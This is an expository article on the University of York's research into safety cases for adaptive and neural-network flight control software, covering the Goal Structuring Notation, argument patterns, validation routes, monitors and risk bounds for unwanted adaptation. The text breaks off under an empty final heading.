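# Tim Kelly, Rob Alexander and colleagues on safety cases for adaptive control software

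## What a safety case is, and why adaptive software is hard to argue for

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for railways, nuclear plants, offshore platforms and aircraft, usually to convince a regulator or customer that the system may enter service. From 2003, a group of computer scientists at the University of York, in England, worked on the harder problem of arguing that control software is safe when its behaviour comes partly from learning rather than from a design written beforehand. Their main examples were neural networks in jet engines, and flight controllers that let an unmanned aircraft adjust to damage.

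Tim Kelly, who was on the University of York's staff from January 1998 to June 2019, was the group's specialist in safety cases. John McDermid had worked there since 1987 and Rob Alexander arrived in October 2002, according to the staff list in the university's *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering*. Zeshan Kurd worked with Kelly on neural networks. Martin Hall-May joined Alexander, Kelly and McDermid for the central study, published as the report *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues, 2007). The European Office of Aerospace Research and Development, a research office of the US Air Force, paid for the study from September 2006 to September 2007. The contract required a review of the rules for clearing flight control software, a survey of existing safety cases for adaptive systems, and an outline of a general approach,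 and each was to end in a report for NASA.

### Hazards, arguments and evidence

*Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), the British Ministry of Defence standard known as Defence Standard 00-56, defines the basic terms. An accident is an unintended event that causes harm, and a hazard is a state of a system that may lead to an accident. For example, an aircraft that no longer responds to its controls is in a hazardous state, which may lead to a crash. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity.

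In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) says that absolute safety is unobtainable, so the writer of a safety case must convince someone that the system is safe enough by some standard of tolerable risk. The British standard is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which a risk meets when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The writer must also specify the context, since almost anything is dangerous in the wrong use, including Kelly's example of a house brick.

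The practice is older than the York work. *Safety Cases*, a critical review of the field, traces it to the nuclear industry of the 1950s and its conceptual basis to the 1990s, when Kelly and McDermid were among the main contributors. Kelly connects its wider spread in Britain with accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash. Both industries had safety standards, but the designers and operators had failed to show that they had thought about safety systematically. Under the regulations that followed, they had to produce the safety argument themselves instead of only pointing to a list of the regulator's requirements.

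Kelly reviewed a number of safety cases and found that writers often supplied hundreds of pages of evidence, such as fault trees (diagrams of how smaller failures combine into a larger one), without explaining how it supported the safety objectives. Other projects left the argument too late. At the Sellafield Alpha Reduction Plant, a nuclear facility, the designers worked largely independently of the people preparing the safety case. Successive proposals had hazards that ruled out a convincing argument, and only the third redesign, in which the two groups combined their work, produced an acceptable plant. Alexander and colleagues conclude that designers of adaptive controllers should likewise choose the safety argument while they are choosing the architecture.

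There are two broad kinds of argument. A product argument relies on evidence about the system itself, such as how it performs in tests, how it behaves when a part fails, and what stops a fault from becoming an accident. A process argument relies on how people built the system, for instance that they used a programming language and testing regime suited to the level of risk, or that they complied with a standard. Kelly notes that engineers usually regard process arguments as weaker, though useful alongside a product argument. Careful work makes faults less likely, but a record of it does not show that this particular system is free of them.

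### The Goal Structuring Notation

In the 1990s the York group developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing these arguments. According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, the researchers first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument directly to industrial safety cases. But engineers needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail, so the group combined Toulmin's ideas with software engineering methods for breaking goals into smaller ones. Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis set out the method in full.

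One of Kelly's small examples concerns the control system of an industrial press. Its main elements are these:

- A goal is a claim. The top goal is that the logic of the control system is fault free.
- A strategy is a way of breaking a goal into smaller ones. Kelly uses two here: show that the system meets all its safety requirements, and show that the logic contains none of the identified software hazards.
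- Context states what a claim or strategy takes as given, in this case the list of identified software hazards.
- A solution is GSN's word for evidence. One of the lower goals is that the press can close unintentionally after its point of no return only if a component fails. Beneath it sit the results of a fault tree analysis and of tests aimed at that hazard.

A reader can quickly see where to challenge the argument. For example, if the list of hazards is incomplete, the second strategy proves less than it seems to, however good the tests are.

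A single diagram can contain both product and process arguments. In *Safety Case Patterns*, Kelly and McDermid use both to support the claim that a control system is safe. The product branch contains the claims that the first hazard has been eliminated, the second has a probability below one in a million per year, and the third has a probability below one in a thousand per year. The process branch contains the claim that the programmers worked to a level of rigour that matches the hazards.

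GSN became common in British industry. The University of York, citing the software firm Adelard, reports that 75 per cent of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN by about 2013. Wide use does not show that the arguments are sound, because a clear diagram can still present a poor argument. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, the public inquiry found serious weaknesses in the aircraft's safety case, but described GSN as a useful way to present a complex argument.

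### Patterns

Engineers had always reused safety arguments, mostly by copying text from the last project. Kelly and McDermid saw several dangers in this. The new system might break an assumption that the old one satisfied, nobody could trace where a faulty argument had spread, and projects lost the reasons an argument had worked when experienced people didn't write them down.

Their remedy was the safety case pattern, an idea that came from architecture by way of software. The architect Christopher Alexander had tried to write down what makes certain arrangements of buildings succeed, such as a courtyard that people have a reason to pass through. Software designers borrowed the idea for recurring solutions in program design, which they called design patterns, and documented each one under fixed headings such as its intent, where it applies and its consequences. In 1997 Kelly applied the idea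 to safety arguments. A safety case pattern is a GSN diagram with blanks in it, plus a written account of when to use it and when not to.

The simplest pattern in Kelly and McDermid's paper has the top goal "{System X} is Safe". The user fills in the system's name, lists every function that affects safety, and argues for the safety of each one separately. Two functions that are safe on their own may be dangerous together, so the pattern has a further branch in which the user argues either that the functions are independent or that their interactions cause no hazard.

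Kelly's ALARP pattern, dated February 1997, is more elaborate and divides hazards into three classes by level of risk. The user must show that no intolerable risks remain, that the risks in the lowest class are negligible, and that every risk in between is as low as reasonably practicable. For a hazard in this middle class, the user must argue that it is unavoidable if the system is to give some benefit, that the designers have taken steps to reduce the risk, and that reducing it further would be disproportionately costly. The accompanying notes warn that if the definitions of the three classes leave a gap between them, the argument could miss a hazard.

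Patterns of this kind summarise arguments that have already succeeded. No such arguments existed for adaptive flight control, so Alexander and colleagues had to derive their patterns from first principles and therefore called them tentative.

### Two regimes for approving software

The York authors considered two sets of rules. The first was DO-178B, the 1992 guidance for aircraft software, whose most demanding level is level A. *Software Safety Arguments*, by Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, describes standards of this kind in general terms. Such a standard lists processes for each level of criticality, and developers show that their software is fit for use mainly by appeal to the standard, with supporting evidence such as tests. *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, by the computer scientist John Rushby, gives the basic requirements for the code, which must implement exactly what the specification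 calls for and should be deterministic and traceable to requirements.

This works well when the specification is worth implementing. Rushby explains that engineers design the control law for a classical flight controller using a mathematical model of the aircraft, and verify its properties against that model. They also check that it tolerates differences between the model and a real airframe, such as dents, dirt and uneven weight. After these checks, programmers turn the control law into code under DO-178B, and flight tests follow. DO-178B deals with the correctness of the code, which is a separate matter from the safety of the control law.

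Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, credits such standards with a solid basis in experience, since they can incorporate lessons from earlier systems. But that takes time, and Rushby expects them to do less well where innovation outpaces experience. Adaptive systems also face a more specific obstacle. *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a study of DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, finds that the standards' methods of testing against requirements assume software that does not adapt.

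The second regime was Defence Standard 00-56. Its fourth issue came out on 1 June 2007 and mostly clarified an interim issue of December 2004. Under the standard, a contractor must supply a safety case but may choose the form of the argument. Menon, Hawkins and colleagues write in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* that earlier British military standards prescribed how to reach safety, while this one states what the contractor must achieve. Alexander and colleagues concentrated their literature survey on the British defence standards largely because these left room for what they called "non-standard" arguments, although their readers at NASA were more likely to work under American rules. They left a full treatment of DO-178B and the US military standard for the next phase of the project.

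Despite this freedom, the Ministry of Defence required argument and evidence in proportion to the risk, the complexity of the system and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances, all of which would be high for a self-adjusting flight controller. It also required diverse evidence, so that an error in one item could not invalidate the whole case. Contractors had little guidance on how much argument and evidence was enough. Menon and colleagues report that this caused difficulty for many projects, including the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, where the project team had trouble determining whether the engine control and cockpit display software was safe.

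### What makes a system adaptive

By Alexander and colleagues' first definition, a system is adaptive if nobody can predict its behaviour from the software's initial design, its current and recent inputs, and the condition of the hardware, including any failed parts. Their example is a neural network that keeps learning in flight and so compensates for wing damage that has changed the aerodynamics of an unmanned aircraft. This definition is narrower than the loose sense in which every controller adapts. It excludes a controller that simply alters its commands according to measured air pressure, because an engineer can work out before the flight what it will do at any pressure.

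They doubt that anyone can draw a hard line between adaptive and non-adaptive systems, and use a neural network to show what matters for a safety case. One part of the network, the "engine", is the program that takes the inputs, applies what the network has learnt and computes the output. The other part is the learnt material itself, which they treat as a set of rules that the engine interprets. The engine is ordinary deterministic software, so a team could develop it to DO-178B, presumably to level A for flight control, and present a sound safety case that it meets the standard.

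The aircraft's behaviour, however, depends on the rules. If the same engine is given different rules, all the evidence about the engine still holds, but the aircraft may fly quite differently, or not at all. In the paper's terms, the implementation would be verified but the behaviour would not be validated. For a classical controller, analysis of the control law provides that validation. Here nobody has written a control law to analyse, so approval of the code covers only the engine, which was never in much doubt.

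Their second definition therefore describes adaptive systems as those for which conventional approaches to safety arguments "could be misleading". "Misleading" is apt because the engine's level A certificate is genuine, which encourages people to trust it more than they should, whereas a missing certificate would at least make them cautious.

The two definitions cover slightly different systems. Suppose a network finishes its training in the laboratory and never changes again. If its learnt rules count as part of the initial design, its output is predictable from its design and inputs, so it is not adaptive by the first definition. It is still adaptive by the second, because the certificate for its engine would be just as misleading. The second definition better fits the rest of the report, which treats learning before service and learning in flight as two forms of adaptation. But it depends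 on the state of the art, so a system would stop being adaptive once engineers had a standard way of validating what it had learnt. It is also hard to apply to a new controller, because engineers must first understand how the usual argument could fail.

In 2007 there was no such standard way. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, had found no analytical methods for certifying neural networks, which were therefore seldom used for more than advisory roles in safety-critical settings. The British standard, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), now includes a note that with machine learning it may be impossible to trace requirements explicitly through to the software. The note tells contractors to provide alternative arguments in such cases.

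Alexander and colleagues considered formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system has some property, as one alternative. They judged them unattractive because it is hard to build a formal model that closely matches both the adaptive software and its operating environment. They settled on product arguments as the main support for any adaptive system, with process arguments in a secondary role to show that programmers implemented the engine correctly and that the search for hazards was thorough enough.

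## Choosing what to claim and validating the controller

A team that argues mainly from the product must next choose what to claim about it. Alexander and colleagues offer two top-level claims and two ways of validating the controller in support of them. All four depend on a simple classification of how an aircraft can behave.

### Three regions of behaviour

The classification divides behaviour into normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe. They draw these regions as a Venn diagram without defining the boundaries exactly. Their example is again the unmanned aircraft with a damaged wing. If it has lost only the wingtip, a conventional controller can probably hold it level with some extra aileron (the hinged surface that rolls the aircraft), so its flight is abnormal but safe. If it has lost much more of the wing, the conventional controller keeps issuing commands suited to an intact wing, and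 the aircraft rolls out of control. An adaptive controller might learn how the damaged aircraft responds and keep it flying, so the boundary between safe and unsafe depends on the controller as well as the damage.

Three assumptions accompany the diagram. Assumption 1 is that engineers could obtain safe, normal behaviour by conventional means, such as a control law. This requires only that a conventional design exists, at least on paper, to compare with the adaptive one. The aircraft doesn't have to carry a conventional controller for normal flight and a neural network for emergencies.

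Assumption 2 is that adaptive systems are valuable mainly because they enlarge the abnormal but safe region and shrink the unsafe one. In a footnote, Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other benefits, such as greater manoeuvrability, and ask NASA for its opinion. But other benefits would not help this argument. Hauge and Stølen (2011) point out in *Towards Patterns for Handling Safety Critical Adaptive Control Software* that designers who add adaptation to improve performance cannot argue that it improves safety. For example, a controller that learns in order to save fuel has no safety benefit to offset any risk the learning brings.

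Assumption 3 is that classical safety analysis, including probabilistic methods, will not work for every condition in which the aircraft may fly. Fault trees may still be adequate for a jammed actuator, but the behaviour of a learning controller on an aircraft with a broken wing needs a less standard argument.

They also give two principles. Principle 1 is their preference for product arguments, and Principle 2 is that the core of the argument should be that adaptation brings a benefit "without any increase in risk". This wording is ambiguous. If a controller saves ten damaged aircraft but destroys one healthy one, total risk has fallen but the risk to healthy aircraft has risen. This controller would fail under the first of the two top-level claims, which takes the stricter view.

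### RC1: at least as safe as a conventional system

The claim labelled RC1 is that the adaptive system is at least as safe as a conventional one. It has three sub-goals and an assumption:

- RC1G1: in the normal region, the adaptive system behaves the same as a conventional system.
- RC1G2: it also behaves the same in the region that is abnormal but safe for the conventional system.
- RC1G3: it is safe in some of the region that is unsafe for the conventional system.
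- RC1A1: behaviour intended for that third region cannot increase the risk in the other two.

"The same" means close enough that any difference has no material effect on safe flight. So an adaptive controller may move the ailerons a little differently on an intact aircraft, as long as the aircraft flies about as well. The comparison is harder if the conventional system is a piloted aircraft, because some manoeuvres may be acceptable only without a pilot on board, and because human behaviour is hard to characterise.

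RC1G3 is a modest goal, since a controller that copes with one kind of wing damage would meet it. It also doesn't cover the rest of the unsafe region, where the adaptive system could be worse. For example, a conventionally controlled aircraft might crash in a field at once, while an adaptive controller might keep the same aircraft in the air until it crashed in a town. Because the diagram has only one category for unsafe behaviour, the team would have to address differences in severity elsewhere in the safety case.

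RC1A1 is needed because engineers can only check on a limited number of flights that the two systems behave the same on a healthy aircraft. If they always did, adaptation couldn't have made the aircraft less safe, but the checks could miss a rare error. For example, the controller might misread a gust or a faulty sensor as wing damage and start compensating for damage that isn't there. It could do this in service even after matching the conventional controller on every test flight.

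Rushby, who worked on the same problem for NASA, thinks a certification authority might relax its concerns about an adaptive system that operates only when the aircraft is probably doomed, but would have "extreme concern" about whatever switches the system on. Rushby cites American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997 as a precedent. The pilots of an Airbus A300 were recovering from a violent upset, and the aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. A fault-detection mechanism treated this reading as implausible and reset the flight displays, so the pilots lost their instruments when they most needed them. The aircraft had no adaptive controller, but RC1A1 rules out the same kind of mistake.

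The number of healthy flights makes such mistakes especially costly. In a formula for the risk of a system that switches to adaptive control, Rushby gives the contribution from unwanted switching as

(1 − *f*) × *c* × *P*

where *f* is the proportion of flights that need adaptation, *c* is the cost of adapting when the aircraft should not, and *P* is the probability that the switching mechanism is flawed in a way that allows this. Nearly all flights need no adaptation, so 1 − *f* is close to one. The cost is presumably large, so *P* must be very small.

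Suppose, for illustration, that one flight in 100,000 suffers wing damage that would destroy a conventionally controlled aircraft, and that adaptation saves every one of these aircraft. If unnecessary adaptation also destroys one healthy aircraft in every 100,000 flights, adaptation does not reduce the number of aircraft lost.

RC1A1 is too important to be an assumption, which a writer can state in GSN without supporting it. Alexander and colleagues say that it should perhaps be a goal, with its own argument and evidence. They suggest supporting it by showing either that the damage-handling part of the software cannot activate in the regions that were already safe, or that it does no harm if it does. The first option depends heavily on limits, monitors and damage detection, for which they outline separate patterns.

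### RC2: as low as reasonably practicable

The alternative claim, RC2, is that the risk meets the ALARP test. It has four sub-goals:

- RC2G1: the adaptive system provides safe behaviour where the conventional system would be unsafe.
- RC2G2: nobody could obtain this benefit without adaptive techniques.
- RC2G3: the cost of reducing the risks of adaptation any further would exceed the benefit.
- RC2G4: the remaining risk is tolerable.

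For the damaged aircraft, RC2G1 requires evidence that the controller can keep it flying. RC2G2 is harder to support because it is a claim about every other design. A fixed controller with generous safety margins might cope with the same damage, and so might a stronger wing. RC2G3 depends on the development methods, including how the team trained any neural network, so the safety case again needs process arguments.

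As worded, RC2G3 is also weaker than the usual ALARP test, under which a safety measure can be rejected only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Alexander and colleagues simplify the test deliberately, and say a stricter one would change a parameter in the argument but not its structure. A British contractor would still have to apply the stricter test wherever the regulator required it.

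RC1 doesn't use costs directly, and it doesn't require the team to show that adaptation is the only solution. But it only measures safety relative to a conventional system. If conventional unmanned aircraft of this kind crash too often, an adaptive one could satisfy RC1 and still be unacceptable. RC2G4 deals with this case.

None of RC2's sub-goals specifically protects the healthy aircraft. If a controller saved damaged aircraft but made ordinary flight slightly more dangerous, a team might still call the overall risk tolerable. Alexander and colleagues note that RC1A1 implicitly underpins RC2G3 too, so a team that chooses RC2 has to deal with unwanted adaptation anyway. Adding RC1A1 to RC2 as an explicit goal would be sensible.

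### Two routes to validation

Validation must then show that the controller's behaviour supports these claims. In the first route, V1, engineers make "back to back" checks, giving the adaptive controller and a conventional control law the same situations and comparing the results. In the second, V2, they show without this comparison that the adaptive controller has adequate control and handling characteristics. Each route has three goals, one for each region. The 2007 report labels both sets V2G1 to V2G3, evidently by mistake, so the first set appears here as V1G1 to V1G3.

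| Region | Unmanned aircraft | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Intact wing | V1G1: compare with the conventional control law | V2G1: show conventional handling qualities |
| Abnormal but safe | Wingtip missing | V1G2: compare with the conventional control law | V2G2: show acceptable handling qualities |
| Unsafe under conventional control | Much of the wing missing | V1G3: simulate assumed kinds of damage | V2G3: show acceptable handling qualities |

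V1 is attractive for the first two regions because the conventional control law provides a ready-made standard. Engineers can simulate thousands of flights and investigate each one in which the two aircraft diverge. But both simulations normally use the same model of the aircraft, so an error in the model could affect both without causing any divergence. According to a footnote in the report, testing and simulation of this kind may not be adequate.

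V1 provides its best evidence where adaptation is least needed. In the third region, the conventional controller loses the aircraft, so it gives no basis for comparison. V1G3 therefore relies on simulation against "damage hypotheses", which are assumptions about what damage might occur. Alexander and colleagues had no method for choosing or validating these hypotheses and asked whether NASA had any guidance.

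This calculation, which is not from the York authors, illustrates what such simulations can establish. Suppose engineers simulate 10,000 independent flights with a damaged wing and the controller never loses the aircraft. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.0003. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

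For an aircraft that would otherwise almost certainly crash, this is an excellent result. But it applies only to the kinds of damage the engineers simulated, in the same proportions, and only if the simulator is accurate. If every simulated aircraft lost less than a fifth of its wing, the 10,000 flights provide no statistical evidence about losing a third, and neither would more of the same flights. Nearly identical flights also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

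The number of flights needed to support RC1A1 is itself a problem. In the earlier example, the limit was fewer than one healthy aircraft lost to unnecessary adaptation in 100,000 flights. Showing that the controller meets this limit, at the same level of confidence, would take about 300,000 simulated flights without a loss, including flights with gusts and sensor faults that might make it adapt unnecessarily.

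V2 does not need a conventional standard, but engineers must still decide what counts as acceptable handling. Alexander and colleagues suggest borrowing from the severity categories in DO-178B, which describe how much a failure reduces safety margins and adds to the crew's workload. Handling in the abnormal but safe region might have to be no worse than "Major" allows, and handling in the formerly unsafe region no worse than "Hazardous", the next category up. An aircraft with half a wing would then be acceptable if its operator could land it, even if only with great difficulty.

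Ideally, they say, the evidence for V2 would be a by-product of the design process, as in Kurd and Kelly's work on neural networks, where training the network produced data for the safety case. One of the York authors had also seen a proposal for a neural network to measure the fuel in an aircraft's tanks. Its designers would compare the network's estimates with the actual quantity during training, and control the training statistically to put an upper limit on the error. A similar process might make a flight controller converge on acceptable handling.

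The fuel example is encouraging, but they could give no reference for it, and it is an easier problem than handling. A fuel tank contains a definite quantity, so the error in each answer is a single number. Handling has many aspects, and nobody knows in advance exactly how a damaged aircraft will respond. Also, any limit on the error would hold only for cases like those in training.

They also suggest that, for controllers a computer designs by trial and error, engineers could base part of the argument on the function that scores each design. The search may be hard to trust, but the scoring function is usually deterministic and explicitly lists what the engineers want. The engineers would need to be sure that it was complete. If it rewarded a quick return to level flight but left out the strain on the remaining wing, the best-scoring controller might break the aircraft.

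### A comparison in flight

NASA later carried out a flight test that resembles both routes. Cunningham, Cox and colleagues, in *A Piloted Evaluation of Damage Accommodating Flight Control Using a Remotely Piloted Vehicle*, describe 2010 flights of a 5.5% scale model of a transport aircraft. They tested three adaptive control laws, five conventional feedback laws, and a direct link from the pilot's stick to the control surfaces. A pilot on the ground flew a simulated landing approach at a safe height and rated the handling from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control).

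The pilot flew the aircraft intact and then with two levels of simulated failure. The first removed the aircraft's natural tendency to steady itself in pitch and roll, and the second made it unstable. In a separate test, engineers delayed the commands to the control surfaces by increasing amounts until the aircraft became uncontrollable. Cunningham and colleagues used the tolerable delay as a rough measure of robustness.

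| Control law | Intact | Neutral stability | Unstable | Tolerable delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive (composite) | 4 | 4 | 7 | 65 |
| Adaptive (L1) | 3 | 5 | 7 | 105 |
| Adaptive (derivative-free) | 4 | 6 | 9 | 105 |
| Robust linear (H-infinity) | 3 | 5 | 10 | 185 |
| Linear with engine control | 5 | 7 | 10 | 110 |
| Linear optimal (LQR-PI) | 4 | 7 | 9 | 70 |
| Linear optimal (LQR) | 4 | 7 | 9 | 200 |
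| Stability augmentation | 3 | 8 | 10 | over 200 |
| Direct link | 4 | 10 | not flown | not reported |

The results support RC1G3 and RC2G1, at least for this aircraft. Two adaptive control laws kept the unstable aircraft controllable with a rating of 7, while every conventional one scored 9 or 10. The results also show why RC2G2 is difficult. With the milder failure, the robust linear controller scored 5, the same as one adaptive controller and better than another, so a team could claim that adaptation was necessary only for the more severe failure.

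The ratings for the intact aircraft were similar for both kinds of controller, as RC1G1 would require. But the adaptive controller with the best ratings after failure tolerated the least delay. Controllers that handle similarly in ordinary conditions can therefore differ in robustness, so engineers using either V1 or V2 would need to test robustness separately.

This is thin evidence for a general comparison, because a single pilot flew the tasks, usually once each, and the weather varied between flights. Cunningham and colleagues call it a screening study and warn against comparing the design methods directly. The fairest comparison is probably between the derivative-free adaptive controller and the LQR controller, which came from the same designers and flew on the same day in very smooth air. Their ratings differed by one point with the milder failure and were otherwise identical.

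### The status of the patterns

Alexander and colleagues had no earlier safety cases to generalise from, so they relied on considerable judgement and thought it "highly improbable" that all of their patterns would last. The patterns don't form a complete argument, because the details depend on the design. For instance, a team using a Bayesian network, which represents knowledge as linked probabilities, would have to justify those probabilities.

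They left the full GSN diagrams to a second phase of the project and expected some patterns to change in the process. Hauge and Stølen cite the resulting report as *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software: Safety Case Patterns*, by Alexander, Kelly and McDermid, and date it to 2008, though another citation gives October 2007. The report does not appear to be publicly available, and Alexander's university page lists neither it nor its predecessor. The June 2007 outline is therefore the best available account of these patterns, and it is unclear whether the second phase turned RC1A1 into a goal.

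## Keeping a learning controller within safe limits

Tests and simulations cover only some of the situations an aircraft will meet, so Alexander and colleagues also considered how a design could limit an adaptive controller in the rest. They describe three design decisions: where to put the limits, whether to detect that the aircraft has left normal flight, and whether the controller learns before or during service.

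### The design decisions

Some commercial aircraft already limit their actuators, the devices that move the control surfaces. A limiter may cap how fast an actuator moves or how long it can run at full speed. Such limits are attractive for an adaptive controller because the controller could learn freely within a range known to be safe, and most of the safety argument would concern the limiter.

Engineers set these limits for an intact aircraft, but one that has lost part of a wing may stay level only if an aileron moves further and faster than it would in normal flight. A limiter that blocked this movement would cause the crash that adaptation was supposed to prevent. Alexander and colleagues therefore assumed that the limits must apply to the motion of the whole aircraft. They also considered a hierarchy, in which an aircraft-level limiter could overrule the actuator limits, but thought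 it might be difficult to design. Both approaches require the system to know enough about the aircraft's path to apply the limits. They said they lacked the technical competence to judge whether it could, and asked NASA for guidance.

Each option commits the designer to proving different things:

| Option | What the designer must show |
|---|---|
| B1: limits built into the controller | The controller itself keeps the aircraft close to its intended flight and within safe bounds |
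| B2: limits imposed by a monitor | The monitor can detect a departure from intended flight, and can change the controller's commands enough to correct it |
| D1: detect changes of flight regime | The flight sensors reveal the boundary of safe flight, the control mode changes in time, and false alarms are acceptably rare |
| D2: no explicit detection | The controller can respond to the way the aircraft is flying, with enough capability and authority to manage without detection |
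| OL1: on-line adaptation | The controller passes validation, learning does not endanger flight that was already safe, the controller copes with as much damage as possible, and learning cannot corrupt the normal control software |
| OL2: off-line adaptation | The controller passes validation, and programmers implemented it as specified |

B1 and B2 apply only up to what they call an "extreme loss of capability", such as the loss of both wings, after which no controller could save the aircraft. Under B2, the designer could use a conventional controller and put the adaptive software in the monitor. But the monitor would need authority to overrule the flight controls, which could complicate certification. If it does, they think B1 may be preferable.

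D1 is difficult because aircraft generally have no sensors for damage, so the system has to infer from the aircraft's motion that it is approaching, say, a stall. D2 avoids this problem. It may also cope better with a failed sensor, but only if D1 needs sensors that the controller doesn't already use. D2 also gives the adaptive software authority over healthy aircraft on every flight, so a designer who chooses it relies heavily on showing directly that the aircraft handles well, as in V2.

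Off-line adaptation can prepare a controller only for damage that the engineers imagined and for cases in between. On-line adaptation can respond to the damage that occurs, so it should be more effective, though Alexander and colleagues call this a hypothesis and did not test it. It is also much harder to make a safety case for on-line adaptation. To show that the controller copes with as much damage as possible, they suggest simulating credible and challenging damage and measuring how close the controller gets to the extreme loss of capability before it fails. They doubt that there is a simple way to measure this.

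The decisions also affect each other. Keeping a conventional controller separate from an adaptive monitor makes it easy to argue that learning cannot corrupt the normal software, but this design depends on detecting when to intervene. If the controller must also learn in flight, it has to do so before the aircraft becomes unsafe, which they expect to be particularly challenging.

### Limits built into a neural network

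Kurd and Kelly had been working on built-in limits since 2003, when they proposed four safety criteria for neural networks:

- **Correct mapping.** The network produces the right output for each input, over all or part of the function that the engineers want.
- **Predictable and repeatable behaviour.** Learning something new does not spoil an output that was previously valid.
- **Tolerance of faulty inputs.** The network detects and suppresses bad data, or remains safe despite it. This criterion is optional, since some applications may not need it.
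- **No hazardous outputs.** The output is safe whatever the input, for instance because a monitor or a fixed bound restricts it.

The criterion of correct mapping is hard to meet because an ordinary network spreads what it has learnt over many numerical weights, which mean little to a reader. Kurd and Kelly wanted an argument based on what was inside the network because they did not think it was enough to feed it inputs and observe the outputs.

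*Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2007) relaxed the earlier wording, requiring the mapping to be "safe" instead of "correct". A network may then perform only part of the desired function, provided that engineers have dealt with the hazards in that part. This is more realistic, because engineers often choose a neural network when nobody can write down the complete function.

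Their solution was the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN), a constrained network built from fuzzy rules (Kurd and Kelly, 2007, *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*). A fuzzy rule might be "if engine speed is high, open the guide vanes wide", where "high" is a matter of degree. At 85% of full speed, for example, this rule might apply strongly and a rule for medium speed weakly, and the network would blend their outputs. A safety engineer can read such a rule and consider what would happen if it were wrong.

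Kurd, Kelly and Austin describe how to develop networks of this type:

1. Experts write down the rules they know, and analysts examine how these could lead to hazards.
2. Engineers insert the rules into the network and train it. At this stage, training can change the rules and add new ones.
3. Between rounds of training, engineers extract the rules and check them for hazards. They can correct a rule by hand or design further training.
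4. Analysts then determine how far the rules may safely change, and engineers build these limits into the network.
5. In service, the network can adjust its existing rules within the limits but cannot add new ones.

Suppose a rule sets a guide vane to 20 degrees on a new engine, and the analysts let learning change the angle to anything between 17 and 23. As the engine wears, the network might settle on 22, but even a faulty sensor could not cause it to learn an angle of 30. The analysts would argue in the safety case that every angle in the permitted range is safe, so they would not have to predict the final one.

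Alexander and colleagues thought the method might make on-line learning acceptable because engineers would assure the limits rather than the exact behaviour. For controllers that adapt all the time, Rushby similarly suggests proving that the system is safe for any values of the learnt parameters, so that learning would affect only performance.

In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd and Kelly (2005) applied SCANN to a model of an aircraft engine. They worked through the whole development process to show how each stage contributes to a product argument, and reported that the network could adapt as the engine degraded and was more cost-efficient than conventional approaches. The results came from a simulation, so they suggest that the method is practical but not that a SCANN would be safe on a real engine. Gradual wear is also a favourable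 case, because analysts can foresee it and set the limits accordingly, which is harder to do for sudden damage.

### The cost of switching wrongly

With a monitor, safety depends on when the monitor intervenes. The expression given earlier for unwanted switching is the second part of Rushby's upper bound on the total risk:

risk ≤ *f* × *c*₁ × (*C* + PA1 × PB1) + (1 − *f*) × *c*₂ × PB2

The first part is the risk of failing to switch during flights that need adaptation, where *f* is the proportion of flights that need it and *c*₁ is the cost of not adapting on one of them. In the second part, *c*₂ is the cost of adapting wrongly (earlier called *c*), and PB2 is the probability of a flaw that could cause wrong adaptation (earlier called *P*).

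Rushby's slides don't define *C*, PA1 or PB1, but related work suggests what they mean. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system with a conventionally engineered channel, A, and a second channel, B, so simple and well analysed that it may be perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, explain that the probability of system failure is at most the probability that A fails multiplied by the probability that B is not perfect. PA1 is therefore presumably the probability that the conventional channel fails, and PB1 the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could make it miss an emergency. *C* is presumably an allowance for mistakes that affect both.

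Suppose, for illustration, that one flight in 100,000 needs adaptation and that either mistake destroys one aircraft. Let *C* be 0.001, PA1 0.1 and PB1 0.01, so the bracket equals 0.002. The risk from failing to adapt is then 0.00001 × 0.002, or one aircraft lost per 50 million flights. But if PB2 is 0.001, the bound on the risk from unwanted adaptation is about one aircraft per 1,000 flights. Without adaptation, the operator would lose only one aircraft per 100,000 flights.

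The bound is pessimistic because it assumes a flawed monitor would misfire on every healthy flight. A real flaw might cause misfires much less often, but the designer would need evidence of this.

If the designer could lower PB2 to one in a million, the bound on losses from unwanted adaptation would fall to one aircraft per million flights. With PB2 still at 0.001, the bound would be the same if the adaptive controller lost only one in every 1,000 healthy aircraft it took over by mistake. The adaptive controller is therefore worth testing thoroughly on healthy aircraft, even if it should never have to fly one.

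The designer must also choose what to monitor. Rushby thinks software requirements are a poor choice because they are too local, and software may meet them while the whole system is in a bad state. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because of a fuel emergency. Both fuel computers had faults, and the one rated healthier took control although it could not send its outputs to the rest of the aircraft. The backups did not start because the computers did not indicate that both had failed.

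Rushby would instead monitor the assumptions in the conventional controller's safety case. If one of them no longer holds, the argument that this controller is safe no longer applies, which is a good reason to switch. But some assumptions are hard to sense. The safety case may also be wrong, in which case a monitor that works correctly would still check the wrong things. Rushby considers this the most likely source of imperfection.

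### When fixed limits become invalid

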